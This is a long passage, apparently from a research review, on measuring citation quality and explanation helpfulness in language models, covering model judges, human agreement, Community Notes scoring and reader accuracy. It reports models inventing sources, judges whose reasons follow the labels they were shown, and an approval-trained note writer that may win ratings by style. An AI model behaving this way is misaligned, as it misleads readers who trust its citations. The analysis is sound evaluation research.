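| LLaMA3.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
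| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All six models already gave higher scores to human-picked evidence when they tested a single passage. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 0.07 whether it tested one passage or all of them. People had favoured the evidence picked by GPT-4 by 0.11. The result reversed because models replaced people as judges, not because the test covered more passages.

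The paper's account fits the two weaker models better. With GPT-4 judging GPT-3.5's explanations, the advantage of human-picked evidence grew from 0.03 when one passage per explanation was tested to 0.11 when all were. For LLaMA2's explanations, a deficit of 0.05 became an advantage of 0.10. These shifts are still odd, because a passage drawn at random from each explanation should on average score the same as all of that explanation's passages together. Testing more passages should make the averages steadier without pushing them in one direction, yet LLaMA2's score with its own evidence fell from 0.55 to 0.40. One possible reason is that the full test included passages LLaMA2 had never cited, which can only score 0, while the sample was drawn from passages with a citation to hide. Another is that explanations with many passages counted for more in the full average.

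#### People against model judges

People and models still disagree about GPT-4's explanations. Chance does not obviously explain the human result. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations over 100 explanations, the human gap of 0.11 is about two and a half times its standard error, while the judge's gap of 0.07 is less than twice its standard error. This is only a rough guide because both conditions use the same 100 claims. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, people found almost no difference between the two kinds of evidence.

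GPT-4's preference came mostly from precision. When it judged its own explanations with every passage tested, recall was 0.96 with human-picked evidence and 0.95 with its own, while precision fell from 0.56 to 0.50. So the judge accepted the citations about equally often in both conditions, but picked more extra sentences when GPT-4 had chosen the evidence. Those explanations were longer, at about 171 tokens (words or parts of words) against 141, so a judge that picks too freely had more sentences to pick from. With GPT-4's own evidence, the human annotators' precision rose from 0.62 to 0.72 and their recall from 0.67 to 0.79.

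For the weaker models, the judge's recall also fell, from 0.88 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.77 to 0.61 for LLaMA2. This looks more like a real decline in citation quality, since the judge rejected more of the places where the models had put citations.

#### The size of the evidence sets

The share of GPT-4's explanations that were fully attributed fell from 31% when people picked the passages to 9% when GPT-4 picked them. This is the most striking evidence for having people pick the passages, but GPT-4 also picked more of them, 5.07 on average against 3.16, and an explanation with more citations has more chances to fail.

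If each passage passes or fails independently, set size alone would account for 16 of the 22 percentage points between 31% and 9%. For 31% of explanations with 3.16 passages to pass completely, each passage must pass with a probability of about 69% (0.31 to the power 1/3.16). At that same rate, only about 15% of explanations with 5.07 passages would pass completely (0.69 to the power 5.07). The remaining 6 points correspond to a pass rate per passage of about 62% instead of 69%, a difference close to the modest gap in the average scores.

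The 15% is an approximation, because real passages don't pass independently and the sets vary in size. A fairer comparison would give both conditions the same number of passages. Larger sets are still a fault in one respect, because the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient set.

#### How much people agree on the evidence

The word "essential" also suggests that people's choice of evidence is right and that a model's different choice is a mistake. Xing and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked 75% of the passages that people had picked, but only 40% of the passages it picked were ones that people had also picked, for an F1 of 0.47.

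GPT-4's score of 0.47 is in the same range as a human annotator's, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different reference sets. When Ostrowski and colleagues built PolitiHop, they had two annotators pick evidence for each of the 200 test claims. The annotators' agreement on which sentences counted was 0.437, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A human annotator scored in the same way as the study's evidence-picking software had an F1 of 0.52.

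One reason for the low agreement is that a claim can have several good sets of evidence. The test articles had about four such sets each, counting both annotators' sets. Where PolitiHop lists several sets for a claim, Xing and colleagues chose one at random. GPT-4 may sometimes have picked another approved set, which would count as a mismatch.

"Essential" is therefore too strong a word for GPT-4. The model judges' preference for human-picked evidence is small and comes mostly from extra picks, and the human annotators preferred the opposite. The case that poor selection leads to poor citations is stronger for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, though it depends on model judges alone. Settling the question would require testing every passage in explanations written from evidence sets of equal size.

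### What the score measures

The answer key for the test is the model's own citations. Nobody has checked beforehand that they are right or listed the other sentences that could reasonably cite the same passage. A high score means that an annotator who couldn't see the citation put it where the model did. This is good evidence that the citation is proper, because two independent choices are unlikely to match by accident. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have cited the wrong passage, the annotator may have made a mistake, or the citation may have fit several sentences equally well.

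The rule that each passage could be cited only once makes such ties more common. It also left the model little chance to cite passage 10 for the word "oversized" in sentence 2 about the anglerfish, because passage 10 was already cited in sentence 4 and the prompt forbade citing two passages in one sentence. If the hidden number were 10, a careful annotator could well pick both sentences 2 and 4, and the score would be 2/3 even though the annotator was right and the model had followed its instructions. The annotators' training example about the coronavirus even included a sentence that properly cites two passages, which the models were not allowed to write.

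Incomplete answer keys cause similar problems in other tests. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents, where a system must cite the passage or image that contains the answer. Reports often repeat a fact, for example in a chart and again in the text, but answer keys tend to list only one or a few of those places. In one data set, 28% of questions had a passage outside the key that alone supplied a required fact. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for these passages, the order reversed in 11% of pairs among 65 leading systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 9th to 19th place, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. A language model did most of the annotation, and two people independently reviewed 60 of the questions.

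Yuan and colleagues' answer key omits places in the source, while the key in Xing and colleagues' test omits sentences in the explanation. A similar repair for Xing and colleagues' test would be to check whether the passage supports each extra sentence that annotators pick. That would separate annotators' mistakes from sentences that should have had a citation.

Another approach uses an answer key that the model didn't write. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a citation in a published scientific paper and ask a model with a search tool to find the cited work. On 299 passages from papers published in 2025, the best model tested found it 72% of the time. The key records a human expert's decision, but Choi and colleagues still treat recovering the citation as a proxy. They leave it to later steps to check whether the source supports the claim and whether another citation would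 have been equally valid. Recovery scores need even more caution when the key comes from the model under test.

#### Recognising a sentence without checking it

An annotator can find the right sentence even if that sentence is inaccurate. Xing and colleagues warn about this in their training material, using another explanation about the anglerfish. Its second sentence attributes the information to "a 2021 article on marine life" and says the Facebook picture shows a real specimen, but the highlighted passage traces the picture to a museum exhibit in 2012. The 2021 article must be invented, because Venezky was checking a post from January 2020.

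The sentence is easy to recognise because it is the only one in the explanation that mentions the Facebook post. But the model answer given to annotators is that no sentence can cite the passage, because this one misrepresents it. Annotators who follow the instructions correctly give the citation a score of 0, while those who only look for the sentence about Facebook give it a 1, the score for perfect attribution, despite the invented article.

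The control questions couldn't show how often this happened. In the controls with no right answer, the researchers had removed the sentence altogether, and a missing sentence is easier to notice than a false detail. Adding a wrong date or name to some sentences would have tested whether annotators read for accuracy.

The model judges had less guidance than the human judges did. They were instructed to pick the "most suitable" sentences, considering meaning as well as matching keywords. They could answer that no sentence was suitable, but their prompt contained no warning about sentences that misreport the passage, so a judge that returned the closest match would be following its instructions.

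#### Clues from the other citations

The remaining citations can also help an annotator place the hidden one. When the researchers hid the number 8 in the anglerfish explanation, the number 10 remained after sentence 4. A model that followed the prompt never put two citations in one sentence, so an annotator who noticed this could rule out sentence 4 without reading it. The more passages an explanation cites, the more sentences can be ruled out this way. This might have helped people do better on explanations from GPT-4's larger evidence sets. But it can't fully account for that result, because GPT-3.5's sets were nearly as large, at 4.68 passages, and people did no better on those than on the smaller human-picked ones.

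The prompt for the model judges, as printed in the paper, has a more serious problem. The sample explanation still contains both citation numbers, including the one that should be hidden. The passage appears without its number, so the judge can't match the two by number, but it can see which sentences have citations. For the anglerfish explanation, a judge that picked every sentence with a number after it would score 2/3 on both passages without considering what they meant, and the explanation would count as fully attributed. If the judges received all the explanations in this form, the scores partly reflect how many sentences had citations.

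#### Sentences with no citation

Uncited sentences mostly don't affect attribution F1. Three of the five sentences about the anglerfish have no citation, and they affect the score only if an annotator picks one of them for a passage. Suppose the model had also made up a sentence saying that the largest anglerfish ever caught was nine feet long, with no citation. A careful annotator would not match this sentence to a passage about a museum exhibit, so the score would stay the same. Citation recall, in which every uncited sentence scores 0, would fall from 2/5 to 2/6 if both citations are judged to support their sentences.

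## Whether models can judge citations as people do

To score citation recall, a person or a model has to decide whether each source supports its sentence. Liu and colleagues' annotators judged about 15 examples an hour and earned about $15 an hour. The cheaper alternatives are entailment models, like the one in ALCE, and prompted language models (model judges), like those Xing and colleagues used.

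### What each scorer reads

An entailment model estimates the probability that the sentence follows from the cited passage, and the sentence counts as supported if that probability is above a cut-off. The model's standard for "follows" comes from the labelled pairs of texts it was trained on. It takes no instructions, so raising the cut-off is the only way to make it stricter without retraining.

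In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge. They prompted it with a sentence and a passage, and suggested that it consider whether "according to the citation" could accurately go in front of the sentence, which is Rashkin and colleagues' test written as an instruction. GPT-4o then rated the support as full, partial or none.

The two can differ on a sentence that needs its context. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks about Newton's first law of motion, and the response includes the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia." If the cited passage explains that Newton's first law introduced inertia, an entailment model may still reject the sentence, as with "He was 25 years old", because it can't tell what the pronoun refers to. The judge that Xu and colleagues built can work this out because it receives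 the whole response. The advantage comes from the input rather than the kind of model. GPT-4o in the TREC study read one sentence at a time, so it would have had the same trouble.

More context can also mislead a judge. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 did no better when they added the question and the full response to its prompt. It sometimes rejected a supported claim because the passage didn't answer the question.

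### How closely they agree with people

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer against human labels from seven earlier data sets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on which random guessing scores about 50%. On the four main test sets, with 1,610 claims in all, GPT-4 scored 73.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and an entailment model scored 72.2%. GPT-3.5 reached 77.7% after extra training for the task. On questions set by experts in specialised fields, no scorer got much above 60%.

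The TREC comparison a year later was much larger. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, organises shared tests of search systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied human judges for this one. They and GPT-4o assessed answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. To save money, they checked only the first citation of each sentence. On 22 topics, people judged 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels:

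| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 0.64 |

The average counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs. But two judges who picked labels at random in these proportions would match on about 34%. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

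kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, agreement here is (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33 out of a possible 1. On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the share of matching labels rose to 72%. That figure is weaker evidence of agreement, because seeing the label may have swayed their choices.

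Xu and colleagues used a finer scale, with three annotators rating each sentence's citations from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.774 by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can also handle more than two raters and count small disagreements less than large ones. The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, first determines whether a sentence needs a source. It then lists citations to add or delete and rates the sentence based on those edits.

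On 1,000 responses, CiteEval-Auto's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.668 with the human ratings, where 1 means the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation for citation recall from an entailment model was only 0.223. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the entailment model, since the annotators also marked citations down for redundancy and weak sources, which entailment does not measure. Some of the gain also comes from using a stronger model, since another recall measure that used GPT-4o to judge support reached 0.526.

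Results from 2026 range from excellent to poor. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a DeepSeek model judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims. The model agreed with the annotators (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85). The judge in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies several features of citations, scored 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators.

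*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on 160 of the *AttributionBench* claims. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Their accuracy was 93% and 88% respectively on short factual claims, but 58% and 63% on the experts' questions.

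Some of the disagreement between models and people may come from the human labels. Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and traced about 27% of them to the annotators and the model seeing different text. The annotators had often read the whole web page, but the model got only the extract they had copied from it. Two models that read the same extract could therefore agree with each other and differ from the annotators without being wrong.

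Even the diagnosis of these mistakes is open to dispute. Annotators marked as supported the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The extract discusses the upcoming 2026 tournament and places Ireland's last appearance "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues concluded that the extract alone could not justify the annotators' label. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotators were right and GPT-3.5 had failed to do the subtraction.

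Close agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they agree with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judges on 624 pairs of claim and citation, but its reference labels came from six language models, so a high score shows how closely a cheaper judge matches those models.

Entailment models vary even more between data sets. Ding and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, 0.53 on one set of long answers, and 0.80 on another. Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 0.73 on each of the four sets they tried it on, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the claims.

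### Faults that move the score

#### Leniency and strictness

A lenient scorer raises measured citation recall and makes systems look more alike. On Liu and colleagues' search-engine answers, GPT-4 without written reasoning accepted about 66% of the unsupported claims and rejected only 7% of the supported ones. A scorer with these error rates would give a system with a true citation recall of 70% a score of 85% (0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 66%), and one with a true recall of 50% a score of 80%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 20 points to 5, though their order is still correct.

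Some newer judges err by being too strict. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the DeepSeek model disagreed with an annotator 14 times and was stricter each time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that, of the 102 claims one annotator labelled, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported. A strict judge lowers the citation recall score, which a reader might mistake for a sign of worse citations.

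The same model can be lenient in one setting and strict in another. GPT-4o judged citations more generously than people did at TREC. But in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on 208 scientific claims and found that it recognised only 46% of the supported claims, though it correctly flagged 92% of the rest. Instructions also affect which mistakes a model makes. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, it mostly made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other.

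Goo and colleagues then ran five scorers on the same cited answers from research assistants built on language models. The share of citations scored as unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient scorer to about 18% with the strictest. They attributed much of the difference to strict scorers rejecting good citations, since the strictest had recognised only 25% of the supported claims in their test. But that error rate can't hold for the research assistants' answers, because a scorer that rejected three-quarters of the good citations would have flagged at least 75% of all citations, not 18%. A scorer's error rates on one data set are a poor guide to its errors on another, so they can't simply be used to correct the reported share of unsupported citations.

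#### Reading only part of the source

Many entailment models accept only a few hundred words. A quick solution is to cut off the rest of the passage, but the scorer then misses any support that comes later. Goo and colleagues found that keeping only the opening made the share of citations scored as unsupported several times higher. They moved a window through the whole passage instead and counted support wherever it appeared. Cutting passages short probably lowers scores most for systems that cite long documents, even if their citations are good.

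Length doesn't explain every failure. The entailment model whose score fell to 0.53 on long answers did no better when Ding and colleagues doubled the amount of text it could process.

#### Added sentences

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) tested four scorers by adding up to three sentences to explanations of fact-checked claims. Some of the added sentences were true but irrelevant to the claim, and others were relevant but not supported by the evidence. Either kind should lower the score. For example, adding three unsupported sentences to five supported ones reduces the supported share from 100% to 63%.

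| Scorer | Original explanation | Three unrelated sentences added | Three on-topic, unsupported sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC, a small model trained to spot inconsistencies | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UniEval, a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| G-Eval, a prompted judge (here the small model Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGS, which turns sentences into questions and looks for answers in the evidence | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

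FactCC and UniEval gave lower scores when the topic changed, but not when evidence was missing. Such a scorer deducts points for a true but irrelevant remark and none for plausible details invented about the claim. Invented details are more dangerous in a fact-check because a reader is less likely to notice them. G-Eval's score fell in both cases, but by far less than it should have. All four scorers relied on small models, so a stronger judge might do better.

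#### Reasons that follow the verdict

Many judges also explain their verdicts, which seems to make them easier to check. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether these explanations reflect what led to the verdict. They had a language model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so that neither had better content. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose the better summary and explained why. The researchers changed only the labels between trials, for example by attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software. Any change in the verdict or the explanation therefore came from the labels.

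When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. They also rewrote their reasons when the verdict stayed the same, but how much is uncertain. The paper reports an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its own formula, this would mean that the numerical representations of the old and new reasons pointed in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two short texts about the same summaries.

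The share of changed verdicts fell to between 5% and 22% when Tapwal and colleagues made the judges first write down evidence with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone. These figures may not carry over to citations or to stronger judges, because the experiment covered only summaries and small models. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

If citation judges behave in the same way, a sensible reason doesn't prove that the passage decided the verdict, and something other than the passage, such as the publisher's name, could raise or lower a citation score. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that check whether a cited document is still in force. The judges did very well when their prompt included a correct record of which documents had replaced which. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught far fewer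 outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention that the record and the texts conflicted. Such a judge would score the outdated citations it missed as good. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete largely fixed the problem for three of the four, but it also brought back the false alarms they had raised when working from the texts.

### From agreement to ranking

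The argument for automation has three steps:

1. Model judges agree with people on average.
2. They can therefore replace people.
3. Researchers can therefore rank systems by the judges' scores.

The claim about average agreement holds for some tasks, such as matching clinical claims to short quotations. But most citations are good, so two scorers can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about the bad ones. Goo and colleagues compared three scorers on 300 cited sentences. Agreement between pairs of scorers was 0.90 to 0.96 for supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 for unsupported ones. A score of 1 for unsupported citations would mean that both scorers flagged exactly the same ones. Instead, one scorer accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

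Whether models can replace human judges depends on what the scores are for. At TREC, replacing people with GPT-4o would have raised the average score from 0.53 to 0.64, but it's less clear which figure is more accurate. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge disagreed. Where the first judge had worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31% of the time. Some of the first judges' mistakes were oversights. For example, one found no support for a sentence that said a couple were both 19, although the passage listed both ages.

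Other disagreements were about how much support is enough. On the disputed pairs, the first human judges chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the new judge chose "full support" half the time. Across all the pairs that people judged without help, GPT-4o agreed with fewer than half of their "partial support" labels. Careful people can differ because "partial" covers any sentence from one with a single missing detail to one with a single correct detail. When people disagree this much, agreement with one of them isn't a good test of a judge.

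Goo and colleagues suggest using human labels to calibrate the scorer. People label a sample of citations, and the researchers set the cut-off so that the scorer flags, say, 90% of the bad ones. This works if new bad citations resemble those in the sample. With a cut-off set on easy cases, where the passage was about something else, the scorer caught only 37% of harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Recalibrating on harder cases restores the 90% but gives people more flagged citations to review.

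A model can be useful for ranking systems even if it can't replace human judges, because it can get every score wrong and still put the systems in the right order, as in the example of the lenient judge. The TREC results support using models this way. Thakur and colleagues compared the rankings from people and GPT-4o using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79, so the two rankings agreed on about nine pairs in ten.

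The 45 systems differed widely in quality, though, which makes many pairs easy to order. A developer usually wants to compare two similar systems, and the remaining one pair in ten matters more for that. In one such pair, people gave the systems 0.37 and 0.27, while GPT-4o gave them 0.42 and 0.45. GPT-4o also scored systems higher than people did by amounts ranging from 0.01 to 0.19, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct its scores. That range leaves out one system for which people seem to have judged only a fraction of the sentences.

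A ranking is also unreliable if the judge favours certain systems. Tapwal and colleagues cite research in which judges preferred text from models in their own family. The TREC scores show no clear sign of this. GPT-4o raised the scores of four entries named after GPT-4o by 0.09 to 0.12, close to the average rise of 0.11.

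## Utility: what it means for an explanation to help

Researchers measure whether an explanation helps its reader in three ways. They ask readers to rate it, see whether a community of people with mixed views approves of it, or test whether readers judge the claim more accurately after reading it. The results can conflict because people can like and approve of an explanation that leads them to the wrong answer.

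### Ratings on a sliding scale

Xing and colleagues asked annotators to rate how helpful each explanation was on a slider from 0 to 100, then averaged the five scores for each explanation. The overall averages for the three models, with evidence picked by people or by the model, ranged from 65 to 76.

Xing and colleagues avoided Liu and colleagues' five-point scale because of an argument in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022). Such a scale puts ratings in order but doesn't fix the distances between them, so averaging them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much to the reader as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody can verify.

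If the assumption is wrong, the average can favour the wrong model. Suppose a reader gives two explanations from one model a 4 each, and two from another model a 5 and a 2. The first model has the higher average rating, 4 against 3.5. But if this reader gives a 5 only to explanations that settle the matter, they might value a 5 at 100, a 4 at 50 and a 2 at 40. The second model would then have the higher average value, 70 against 50.

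A slider lets the reader choose how far apart to score the explanations, for example by putting the two middling ones at 50 and the excellent one at 100. Another reader may still mean something different by 50.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Some raters have high standards and give everything a low score, while others are generous or use only the middle of the scale. A simple correction is to convert each person's scores to z-scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A 60 from someone who usually gives 40 then counts as a high score. But a rater who happens to receive the worst explanations will look harsh, and the correction will wrongly raise their scores.

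Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, proposed a Bayesian model that estimates the quality of the texts and the habits of the raters together. They designed it for machine translation, where sliders were already standard. Applied to explanations, it assumes that the score rater j gives explanation i follows a normal distribution:

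score ~ N(μᵢ + βⱼ, 1/τⱼ)

Here μᵢ is the explanation's true utility, βⱼ is how far the rater tends to score above or below it, and τⱼ is the rater's precision, which is higher when their scores stay closer to μᵢ + βⱼ. Suppose two people score an explanation 55 and 80. If their other scores suggest that the first scores 15 points too low and the second 10 points too high, both corrected scores are 70. The model also weights raters by precision, so a rater with a τ of 4 counts four times as much as one with a τ of 1.

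Mathur and colleagues tested the model on a set of translations with many unreliable raters, comparing its estimates with a reference score averaged from 15 reliable ratings. With five raters per translation, the correlation was 0.72, against 0.65 for averaged z-scores. Xing and colleagues tried a version that converts scores to z-scores first and leaves out β, but kept the plain averages because both showed a similar pattern. This is expected, since raters' individual habits largely cancel out over 100 explanations. Calibration matters more for the score of a single explanation.

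The model also treats disagreement between raters as error. That is reasonable for translations, which have a meaning to preserve, but an explanation can help one reader but not another who already knows the material. A rater who checks the evidence and notices mistakes that others miss will also disagree with them often, so the model will give that rater less weight.

### Approval on Community Notes

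In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write short notes with sources to correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it well.

The scoring formula resembles the one for harsh and lenient raters, with an extra term for viewpoint. As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the software codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts each rating as

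μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

In this formula, μ is an overall baseline, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are positions on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. In practice, the scale runs roughly from political left to right. If only one side likes a note, the product fᵤ × fₙ accounts for most of the praise and iₙ stays low. A note appears publicly only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

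A note also needs enough ratings. The software pulls iₙ towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with k ratings,

iₙ = r × k ÷ (k + 9),

where r is the average of its ratings after subtracting the baseline, generosity and viewpoint terms. A note with an r of 0.6 scores only 0.32 after ten ratings and passes 0.40 after 18. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met the main scorer's other conditions, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Only about 9% of all notes appear publicly.

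#### Notes written by models

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts.

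| Outcome | Model's notes | People's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so shown publicly | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Li and Bakker warn against reading the first two rows as a comparison of quality. Their system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66% of their notes before the model's appeared. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the scoring formula makes it harder for notes with fewer ratings to appear publicly. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an r of 0.56 to appear, while one with 51 needs 0.47.

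The warning applies to both rows, because a note with few ratings is less likely to receive either verdict. About 14% of the model's notes received a verdict, compared with 22% of people's. Of the notes that did, 92% of the model's and 81% of people's were judged helpful, which reverses the order in the first row. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the notes that receive a verdict are not a random sample.

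Li and Bakker's better test used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post. When they recalculated the scores from those ratings, the model's notes averaged 0.21 and people's notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences in the shares of notes rated helpful and not helpful were too small to be conclusive. In another analysis, raters who had scored both a model's note and a person's note on the same post gave the two the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the model's note 15.8% of the time and the person's 13.2%.

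The model's advantage also varied with the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"), it was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. This difference matters for a system designed to reward agreement across viewpoints.

#### A writer trained on approval

X's staff describe a much larger system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026). In June 2026, their Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September 2026, a year after X opened the system to AI writers, the daily number of helpful notes from people and AI together had risen by 86%.

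Every stage of the Community Writer is designed to make it more likely that raters will find its notes helpful. One program selects posts likely to receive a helpful note. X trained one of the two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model, keeps the one that another program predicts raters will like best, and runs further checks. After publishing a note, the system tracks its ratings and may delete it after as few as three if it looks unpromising. Deletion saves volunteers' time, but it also removes notes before they can be rated unhelpful, so Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes too.

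Since February 2026, X has also offered collaborative notes, which its model Grok drafts and revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions produced by early May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Grok most often adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Notes generally became more helpful with feedback, most of all when someone had challenged the main claim of the previous draft.

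Yet collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of ratings, and find that collaborative notes mostly cover posts that attract no other notes. Helpful status therefore depends partly on how much attention a note received, and a note without that status may still be useful.

### Whether approval rewards style

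Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GITSEARCH* that a note's helpful status can also reflect "stylistic fluency rather than usefulness", and that raters may reject an accurate note if it leaves out context or answers the wrong claim. Their system identifies information missing from a post and any unfinished notes on it, then searches for that information. Human evaluators preferred its notes to human-written notes with helpful status in 69% of comparisons, mainly because they covered the context better. A note can therefore be better than one that has earned helpful status, although this evidence also rests on people's preferences.

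The labels that raters attached to notes in Li and Bakker's study partly fit the objection, because the model's advantage came from tone and sourcing, with no sign that raters found its notes more accurate. Raters more often credited the model's notes with unbiased language (48% against 46%) and good sources (58% against 51%), and less often called them argumentative (15% against 22%). They found no clear difference in whether notes were incorrect, missed key points or addressed the claim. They called the model's notes unnecessary more often (37% against 26%), frequently because the model had corrected a joke.

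Neutral language still matters, because people may stop reading a correction that insults them. Approval also seems to have been a fairly good sign of accuracy when people wrote the notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure may not hold for a system that learns from past approval, because it can improve its score either by finding better evidence or by sounding more like earlier successful notes, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two.

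### Whether readers judge the claim better

The direct way to find out whether an explanation helps is to give people claims with known answers and count how many they get right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did this with 80 people and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose authors had tried to fool readers. The researchers divided the people into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, while the others also saw:

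- ten paragraphs from Wikipedia,
- an explanation that the model had written from those paragraphs,
- two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, or
- the paragraphs together with an explanation.

People were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with an explanation, and 73% with the paragraphs. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and about two and a half with the paragraphs. On these averages, explanations look more useful than the paragraphs.

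The model's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, however, and the results for those were very different:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't distinguishing between the two. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even where the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model.

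GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a more accurate model would change the averages. If readers behaved the same way, they would score higher with explanations than with the paragraphs whenever the model was right about more than 70% of the claims. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and about 78% with the paragraphs. But readers given explanations would still be right only 35% of the time when the model was wrong, and they would see such errors too rarely to learn to expect them.

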